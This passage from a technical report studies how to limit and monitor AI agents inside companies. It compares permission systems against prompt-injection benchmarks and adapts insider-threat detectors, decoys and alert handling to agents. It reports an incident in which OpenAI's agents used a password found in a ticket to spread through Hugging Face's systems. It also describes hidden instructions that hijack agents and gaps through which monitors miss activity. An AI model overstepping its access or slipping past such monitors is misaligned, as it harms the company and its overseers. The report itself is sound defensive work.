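| MiniScope | A solver proposes scopes and the user approves them | Between the agent and connected services | No attack rate reported | 1–6% slower; no completion rate reported |
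| Progent | A language model drafts it and an approver decides on expansions | Between the agent and its tools | Attack success on AgentDojo was 1.0%, down from 39.9% without it; on a second benchmark, ASB, it was 3.9%, down from 70.3% | Completion rates stayed about the same |
| SEAgent | Developers or service providers label tools and write rules | At each tool call, using the history of the task | Attack success fell from 39.14% to 0% on AgentDojo | 68.29% of calls correct, against 72.97% without it |
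| Conflux | The company's existing access rules | Just before an action takes effect | A conditional proof and checks on small models | Not measured |

SEAgent's 0% isn't clearly better than Progent's 1.0%, because people had checked SEAgent's labels, whereas nobody reviewed Progent's policies. SEAgent lost an average of about five percentage points on ordinary tasks, but its performance varied a lot with the number of tools. With two tools it got 50% of calls right, against 74% for an unprotected agent, but with three or more it did better than the unprotected agent.

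*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should also measure false refusals, delays and the burden on users. None of the four papers covers all three, so it is hard to say which system would suit a working company.

### Official guidance

Official guidance supports small, temporary permissions in general terms. In 2020, NIST, the US standards agency, published guidance on zero trust, an approach in which users and programs don't get access just because they are inside the company's network. The guidance recommends granting access one session at a time, with only the privileges needed for the task.

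OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, lists "excessive agency" among the main risks of applications built on language models. It attributes the problem to too many functions, too many permissions or too much freedom to act without approval. OWASP's separate list of risks for agents includes the misuse of tools and the abuse of identities and privileges.

Guidance specific to agents is still developing. OpenAI points to an AI Agent Standards Initiative at NIST and says many existing frameworks are still being extended to agents. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that an agent start with minimal scopes and request more when it needs them, but each company still has to work out what "minimal" means for an assistant whose job is to search.

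### The case for letting agents read widely

An assistant is often useful because it finds things that nobody knew to look for. For example, an employee might ask why a customer cancelled, when the answer is in another team's chat channel. An assistant with narrow permissions could miss it and answer confidently from the few records it could open. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that agents are valuable because of this flexibility, which tempts developers to give them broad access from the start.

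This is a real loss, and the assistant should at least report when it reaches a limit. A company could also let it search a catalogue of titles and request the sources that look relevant. That would keep much of the benefit, but titles also help intruders. The SolarWinds operators chose targets partly by network name, so the company would have to leave its most revealing titles out of the catalogue.

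Unpredictable tasks are a good argument against fixed permissions, because nobody could have listed the tools Alice's to-do list would require before the agent opened it. The argument is weaker when permissions can grow. Progent's policies expanded during tasks, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. But legitimate and malicious reasons for more access both appear in the text the agent reads, so a company can't safely let that text widen permissions by itself.

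Someone then has to approve the expansions. People who see too many requests pay less attention to each one, as users of Anthropic's coding agent did. The enforcement papers suggest a well-designed system can ask less often. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on the type of user. At 500 requests over that period, that is 90 to 300 confirmations, or about one to three a day.

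That seems bearable, but the users were simulated, so the result doesn't show whether real people would read what they approve. A low number of prompts can also be misleading. MiniScope soon stopped prompting the simulated user who always chose "always allow", because the agent had built up standing permissions again. A company could remove that option for sensitive areas and accept a few more interruptions.

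Controls that make legitimate work difficult can also push people towards tools with less oversight, as OpenAI warns. If an employee gives up on the company's assistant and pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account, the company is worse off. This risk is a strong reason to make new permissions quick to get, though it is a poor reason to leave all 500 sources open overnight.

An investigator reconstructing an intrusion, or a lawyer collecting every document about a dispute, can't work within a cap of 20 sources. For such jobs, a company could grant wide access once, for a few days, to an agent that can't send anything outside the company or log in to other systems. The agent might still read a password, but it couldn't use it or pass it to an outsider. The drawback is that the agent also couldn't look anything up on the web or email its findings to outside counsel.

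For everyday work, limits on what an agent can do after reading have good experimental support, at least against known attacks. The case for limiting the reading itself is based mainly on past intrusions and arithmetic, so a company should be ready to adjust those limits. It can start by checking its logs to see how many sources past tasks used. If 95% of them used 20 or fewer, a cap of 20 would interrupt about two of the assistant's 40 tasks a day. If half used more than 20, either the cap is too low or the assistant has been reading far more than its tasks require, and someone should review a sample of those tasks before raising the cap.

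## Detecting the search for targets before escalation

Narrower permissions slow down an intruder who is looking for targets, but the intruder can still search whatever the permissions allow. A company also needs to detect the search, preferably before the intruder finds a working password. Researchers have tested several detectors on human users. The detectors caught most simulated intruders, but a company that installed one would spend most of its time investigating alerts on false alarms.

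### What triage looks like in records

An intruder triages targets mentally, but this affects which records the intruder opens and in what order. Maloof and Stephens recount in *elicit* (2007) that when the FBI arrested the intelligence analyst Leandro Aragoncillo in 2005, it alleged that he had run "extensive keyword searches relating to the Philippines". He was allowed to use the system, but the Philippines had nothing to do with his assignments.

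*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) gives a fuller record of an intruder whom Clifford Stoll, an astronomer at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, and his colleagues discovered in August 1986. They watched the intruder for ten months instead of blocking access. The intruder tried about 450 computers and got into more than 30, searching files for words such as "nuclear" and "norad". After finishing those searches, the intruder looked for passwords to other systems. This worked well because people had left passwords in files and emails.

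These cases and the Drift intrusion at Cloudflare suggest four signs to look for:

| Sign | Human example | Harmless reason an agent might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually many sources | Stoll's intruder tried about 450 computers | Building a search index |
| Sources unrelated to the task | Aragoncillo's searches about the Philippines | A vague request |
| Interest in credentials or access lists | Stoll's intruder looked for passwords | Helping an employee who is locked out |
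| Counting records before reading them | The Drift intruder counted Cloudflare's accounts and support cases | Estimating how long a job will take |

Each sign has an innocent explanation, so a company has to compare each task with similar ones. Opening 30 sources may be normal when preparing for a lawsuit but is strange when booking a meeting room. The order of reading can also help, because someone sorting targets will probably glance at many sources and return to a few, whereas someone looking up a fact usually stops once they find it.

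### How well detectors have worked on people

Maloof and Stephens built a system called ELICIT to detect employees who used their legitimate access to read things unrelated to their jobs. They turned 284 days of traffic on a company's internal network into more than 91 million events, such as opening, printing or searching for a document. They added each person's job, projects and email contacts, so that ELICIT could compare people with their colleagues.

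ELICIT had 76 detectors, each for one kind of behavior. One flagged sensitive search terms such as "proprietary", another flagged documents from people outside the user's usual circle, and another flagged printing on a different floor, which people did for only about 5% of documents. A statistical model combined the results into a daily score for each person, using probabilities that came partly from three specialists in insider cases. A score above 0.5 out of 1 raised an alert.

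Three members of a red team, who play attackers to test defences, then acted as dishonest employees in six exercises. ELICIT flagged them on 16 of the 19 days they were active (84%), and on the first day in four of the six exercises. On two of the three missed days, the red-team member was collecting software from a server that no detector covered. The researchers discarded two further exercises because a wrong setting had sent the traffic around ELICIT's sensors. An agent that can reach a source by an unlogged route would create the same kind of gap.

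ELICIT also flagged an average of 23 innocent people a day, out of 1,548. Administrative staff in non-technical roles made up 10% of users but caused 39% of the false alarms, nearly six times the rate of other employees. Their work involved a lot of activity across many departments. A general-purpose assistant does similar work, and would probably have been among the users ELICIT flagged most often.

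In *Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection* (2011), Ben Salem and Stolfo studied how to detect intruders who use somebody else's account. They started from the idea that people know their own files and search them narrowly, while an impostor has to look around. Eighteen computer science students recorded their activity on their own computers for about four days each. Other students then spent 15 minutes on an unfamiliar computer with more than 100,000 files, some with instructions to find anything they could use for financial gain.

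For every two minutes of activity, the detector counted the files a person opened and the searches they ran, and measured how much of their activity was browsing folders. It learned each student's normal behavior and flagged departures from it. It caught every two-minute period of malicious activity and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the normal ones. For students who supplied little data, the false alarm rate was 11–15%.

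The volunteers with malicious instructions opened far more files than the others but ran about as many searches, because most of them avoided search tools to hide. A detector that counted only searches would have done badly. The detection rate was perfect, but the detector may partly have learned to tell computers apart, because the normal data came from the students' own computers and the malicious data from a single laboratory machine. The rate also may not hold for a real intruder, who could take much longer than 15 minutes and open files more slowly.

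Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) used 15 months of login records from the file storage company Dropbox to try to catch intruders slightly later, as they moved between machines. Their system, Hopper, looks for chains of logins in which someone switches to another person's credentials and reaches a machine they couldn't have reached with their own.

Suppose Alice logs in to a server, and soon afterwards someone uses that server to log in to a more powerful machine as Bob, an administrator. If Bob hasn't been on the server in the past day, Hopper raises an alert. If he has, the second login may be his own, so Hopper checks how often the logins in the chain occurred over the past month and raises an alert only if the chain is among the most unusual.

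The researchers tested Hopper on 326 simulated attacks and one by Dropbox's red team. It caught 309 of the 327, with about nine false alarms a day. An earlier method, which flagged rare logins, raised nearly eight times as many false alarms when set to catch the same number. Errors in the login data caused nine of Hopper's 18 misses. In the other nine, the attacker used only routes that legitimate users had taken on at least three earlier days.

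| | ELICIT | Search-behavior model | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal activity | More than 91 million events from over 3,900 people | 18 students, about four days each | 784 million logins from 634 accounts |
| Detected | 16 of 19 active days (84%) | Every two-minute period | 309 of 327 attacks (94.5%) |
| Published false alarm rate | 1.5% of people each day | 1.1% of two-minute periods | 0.12% of logins, after filtering |
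| False alarms a day per 1,000 users | About 15 | About 2,600 | About 14 |

The last row converts the published rates to a common scale because one is a share of two-minute periods (1.1%) and another is a share of people (1.5%). Someone who uses a computer for eight hours produces 240 two-minute periods, so a 1.1% rate means between two and three false alarms per person per day. A company could merge alerts that come close together, but it would still have far more to check than with the other two systems. The expected number of alerts per day is therefore a better basis for comparing monitoring products than the percentage.

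### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if real intrusions are rare. If a share b of sessions is bad, and the detector flags a share d of bad sessions and a share f of harmless ones, then the share of alerts that are real is:

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose one session in 10,000 is bad, and the detector catches 95% of bad sessions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million sessions, 100 are bad and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 harmless sessions, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real.

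People tend to overlook how rare bad cases are, a point Axelsson applied to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, about a third of its alerts would still be false. If it flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alerts would be real. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to draw on, but research in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most operators stop trusting an alarm when only half its warnings are false.

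Requiring two signals before raising an alert can help enormously. If both signals have the accuracy above and are independent, detection falls only from 95% to about 90%, while false alarms fall a hundredfold:

| What raises an alert | Bad sessions caught, out of 100 | Harmless sessions flagged, out of 999,900 | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
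| Two independent signals | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two related signals | 90 | 3,000 | 3% |

In the last row, a harmless session that triggers the first signal has a 30% chance of triggering the second, instead of 1%. For example, an agent preparing for an audit will open unusually many sources, including ones that seem unrelated to one another. The second signal then adds little to the first. Overlap matters much less for detection, because two signals that each catch 95% of bad sessions must both fire in at least 90% of them.

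One experiment suggests that the overlap can be large. In *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, Ben Salem (2012) added a second signal to the search-behavior model by checking whether the person had also opened a decoy document. The false alarm rate fell from 1.12% to 0.77%. If the second signal had been independent and had flagged 1% of harmless periods, requiring both would have cut the rate to about 0.01%. The comparison is rough, because Ben Salem may not have required both signals in every case, but the improvement was far smaller than we would expect from independent signals. A company should measure how often its own signals coincide in harmless tasks before relying on the 47%.

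A low share of real alerts may be acceptable if there are few alerts in total. The assistant in the earlier example handles 40 tasks a day, or 10,000 in 250 working days. At the rates above, it would have one bad task and about 100 false alarms a year. That is two false alarms a week, so a person could investigate every alert. A company whose agents handle 10,000 tasks a day would get about 100 false alarms a day, and would probably need a second signal or software to sort them first.

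Axelsson thought that even a manageable number of false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. Maloof and Stephens were less concerned, because the organizations they had in mind were protecting national secrets and would tolerate many false alarms to catch one spy. Both could be right, since people's tolerance for false alarms depends on how much harm a missed threat would do. A company with ordinary records is unlikely to tolerate as many as an intelligence agency would.

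### Decoys

Decoys also reduce false alarms, because no legitimate task should touch one. Almost any access to a decoy is therefore suspicious, and the company doesn't need a model of normal behavior.

Stoll's team used decoys because their intruder never stayed connected long enough for a trace of the telephone line. They invented files about computers for the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile defence programme, and put them on an obscure machine. Only the files' owner and the system manager could read them, and any access set off an alarm. The intruder found the files and read them for more than an hour, which gave technicians time to complete the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to a secretary who existed only in the files to ask for more documents, which showed that the intruder was passing information on.

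Later researchers tested decoys on ordinary computers. In Ben Salem's experiments, well-placed decoy documents exposed every impostor within ten minutes. *Active authentication using file system decoys and user behavior modeling* (Voris, Song and colleagues, 2019) combined decoys with behavior profiles in a study of 160 people. The system had a 95% chance of detecting an intruder within 15 minutes, with at most one false alarm per 40 hours of use. At that rate, 1,000 people working 40 hours a week could set off up to 200 false alarms per working day.

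Slides on the same work from Allure Security Technology, which licensed the patents from Columbia University, also give a detection rate of 68% when 1% of normal activity causes a false alarm, well below the 100% that Ben Salem and Stolfo reported at a similar false alarm rate. The 68% probably refers to short periods of activity, since repeated checks could raise the chance of catching an intruder to 95% within 15 minutes. But the 2011 study also used short periods and had far fewer people, so the larger trial is likely to be closer to what a company would see.

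Decoys suit the early stage of an intrusion because they catch broad searches better than narrow ones. Suppose five of an assistant's 500 sources are decoys. An intruder who reads 20 sources at random has about an 18% chance of touching a decoy. After 200 sources, the chance is about 92%. If the other sources contain two or three real stepping stones, a random search will reach a decoy first about two times in three. An intruder who knows what to look for won't search at random, so the decoys have to look at least as attractive as the real stepping stones.

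But decoys work only if legitimate users leave them alone, and an agent that indexes everything will open all of them on its first day. Even an assistant that reads only 12 sources per task would open a decoy in about 11% of tasks if it chose sources at random, causing four or five false alarms a day. The assistant may also repeat a decoy's invented contents to an employee who asked an ordinary question.

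The company could keep decoys out of the index, but they would then catch only an agent or intruder that went to the original folders, not a hijacked agent that searched through the index. A decoy credential is probably a better choice. The agent can read it without raising an alarm, but any attempt to log in with it raises one, whether by the agent or by a thief who copied the agent's files. This catches the intruder later, when triage is over and escalation is beginning, but the attempt gains them nothing.

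### The warnings about Jack Teixeira

An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents on the chat service Discord and later pleaded guilty. His job was to keep classified networks running, so he had access to intelligence reports he had no reason to read. *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), by the Inspector General of the Department of the Air Force, describes four occasions when colleagues noticed his interest in the intelligence reports.

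In July or August 2022, someone saw Teixeira looking at intelligence websites and told his supervisor, who wrote nothing down. On 15 September, a colleague saw him copying something from an intelligence report onto a sticky note. A superior told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he shredded it. On 25 October, he asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer other questions with what seemed to be top secret information. He was ordered to stop his "deep dives". On 30 January 2023, a colleague saw him reading intelligence reports again.

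After the fourth occasion, the unit gave security officials a much reduced account of its concerns and left out the written memos about the earlier incidents. The officials took no further action. The FBI arrested Teixeira on 13 April, 210 days after the sticky note. The inspector general concluded that three people had deliberately failed to report what they knew, and that a proper report from any of them might have shortened the leak by several months. Some had feared that security officials would "overreact". The Air National Guard later took action against 15 people, according to CBS News.

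Teixeira's colleagues noticed without any software that he was reading material unrelated to his job, which is one of the clearest signs of triage. But the unit had made it less clear what counted as unrelated by encouraging its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings to understand why their work mattered. Some people also believed that anyone with clearance and access to the network could read whatever was on it. A company makes the same mistake if it dismisses an alert about an agent because the agent had permission to open the files.

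The case can't show how often warnings go unheeded, because investigators write such reports only after something has gone wrong. There may be many other units where a supervisor made a call and the reading stopped.

### What carries over to agents

How much an agent searches is the least useful sign that it is looking for targets, because searching is part of its job. ELICIT's trouble with administrative staff suggests that a detector built for specialists would constantly flag a general-purpose AI assistant. A company that responded by raising the threshold would miss more real cases.

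ELICIT's use of context carries over to agents much better. It compared people's reading with their job descriptions, and a company can compare an agent's reading with the request it is working on, which is far more specific. At first, 83% of Maloof and Stephens's events had no user attached, and they spent a good deal of time on this problem, inferring many of the names from what happened just before and after. A company can avoid this problem with agents by giving each one its own identity and including a task number in every log entry.

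The search-behavior model relied on the impostor not knowing the computer, so it is of little use against someone who hijacks an agent that already has an index and doesn't need to search through folders. An agent produces plenty of data to learn from, but its normal behavior can change overnight when the company switches to a new model or rewrites its instructions. Until the detector learns the new behavior, the company should expect false alarm rates more like the 11–15% that Ben Salem and Stolfo saw for students with little data.

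Hopper's central sign, a switch to someone else's credentials, probably carries over best to AI agents. An agent that logs in with a password it found in a ticket, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, is behaving strangely whatever its task. One difficulty is that Ho and colleagues made their data manageable by removing routine automation. Dropbox's security team approved leaving out about 30 repetitive connections between machines, which used only non-human accounts and produced more than 16 million logins. Those accounts could do very little, so the risk was small. But a company that treated its agents as routine automation would stop watching accounts that can read almost everything.

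The other difficulty is that an agent with very broad access may never need a second credential. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness for human users. Dropbox carefully limited its employees' access, and the researchers think that at companies where many people have powerful accounts, fixing permissions would help more than any detector. Narrow permissions therefore limit the damage and also make detection easier, because they force an intruder to do something unusual.

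Results from monitoring AI agents are more recent and less complete. The reviewing model that OpenAI tested after the Hugging Face incident would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI's result doesn't include how many harmless actions the model would also have flagged. An agent reading folders irrelevant to its task may also not look dangerous enough to review.

When Anthropic searched its own transcripts, the first scan filtered out 98% of them but still left millions for a closer look. People can't read that many, so another layer of software has to choose which ones they see.

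None of these results gives both a detection rate and a false alarm rate for agents doing ordinary office work. A company can estimate its own rates by copying Maloof and Stephens's method. It can hide harmless test instructions in documents, see whether they draw the agent away from its task, and count how often the monitor detects this. It would need a fair number of tests, because even if the monitor caught 45 out of 50, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. The false alarm rate is easier to measure because ordinary work supplies thousands of harmless tasks.

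### What an alert should trigger, and who decides

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring signals makes the system useless. A company can avoid both problems by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. This is easier with agents than with employees because pausing an agent doesn't accuse anyone. If 1% of the assistant's 40 daily tasks cause a false alarm and each pause lasts 15 minutes, the delays average about six minutes a day.

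| What the monitor sees | What happens automatically | Who decides what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| One weak sign, such as unusually many sources | The agent can keep using sources it has already opened but can't open new ones | The owner of the next source it wants |
| Two signs of different kinds | The agent pauses, and the company saves the request, the tool calls and the text it read | A security responder, after asking the person who set the task |
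| An attempt to use a credential the agent wasn't given, including a decoy | The agent stops, and the company revokes its access and replaces the credential if it is real | The head of incident response |

The first response has to be automatic because agents work quickly. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours, and an intruder reading a company's mail might need only minutes. People should decide whether the agent can start again. If nobody answers the alert, the agent should stay paused.

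The person who decides whether to close an alert shouldn't depend on the agent's output. The staff who handled OpenAI's alert on 27 June let the evaluation continue, and Teixeira's superiors had a unit to run. The people closest to the work should still give their view, since they often know the innocent explanation, but they shouldn't be able to close the alert or choose what the security team sees. Teixeira's case suggests that the security team should automatically receive the original records and any earlier alerts about the same agent, because each of the four incidents might have had an excuse, but together they were hard to explain away.

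Stoll's team had good reasons to leave their intruder connected. They wanted to know who it was, and they could cut the connection if the intruder began deleting files or add noise to the line when it started copying sensitive ones. A company has less to gain from letting a hijacked agent run. If the company has saved everything the agent read, it already has the hidden instructions and can study them while the agent is paused. Letting the agent keep reading may disclose information that the company can't take back.

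The team knew the intruder was reading its email, so it kept its security discussions to the telephone and sent a few false emails to make the intruder feel safe. Similarly, an agent with access to company email could read alerts about itself, and so could anyone who had hijacked the agent. The alerts, the list of decoys and the monitor's settings should be stored where the agent can't search.
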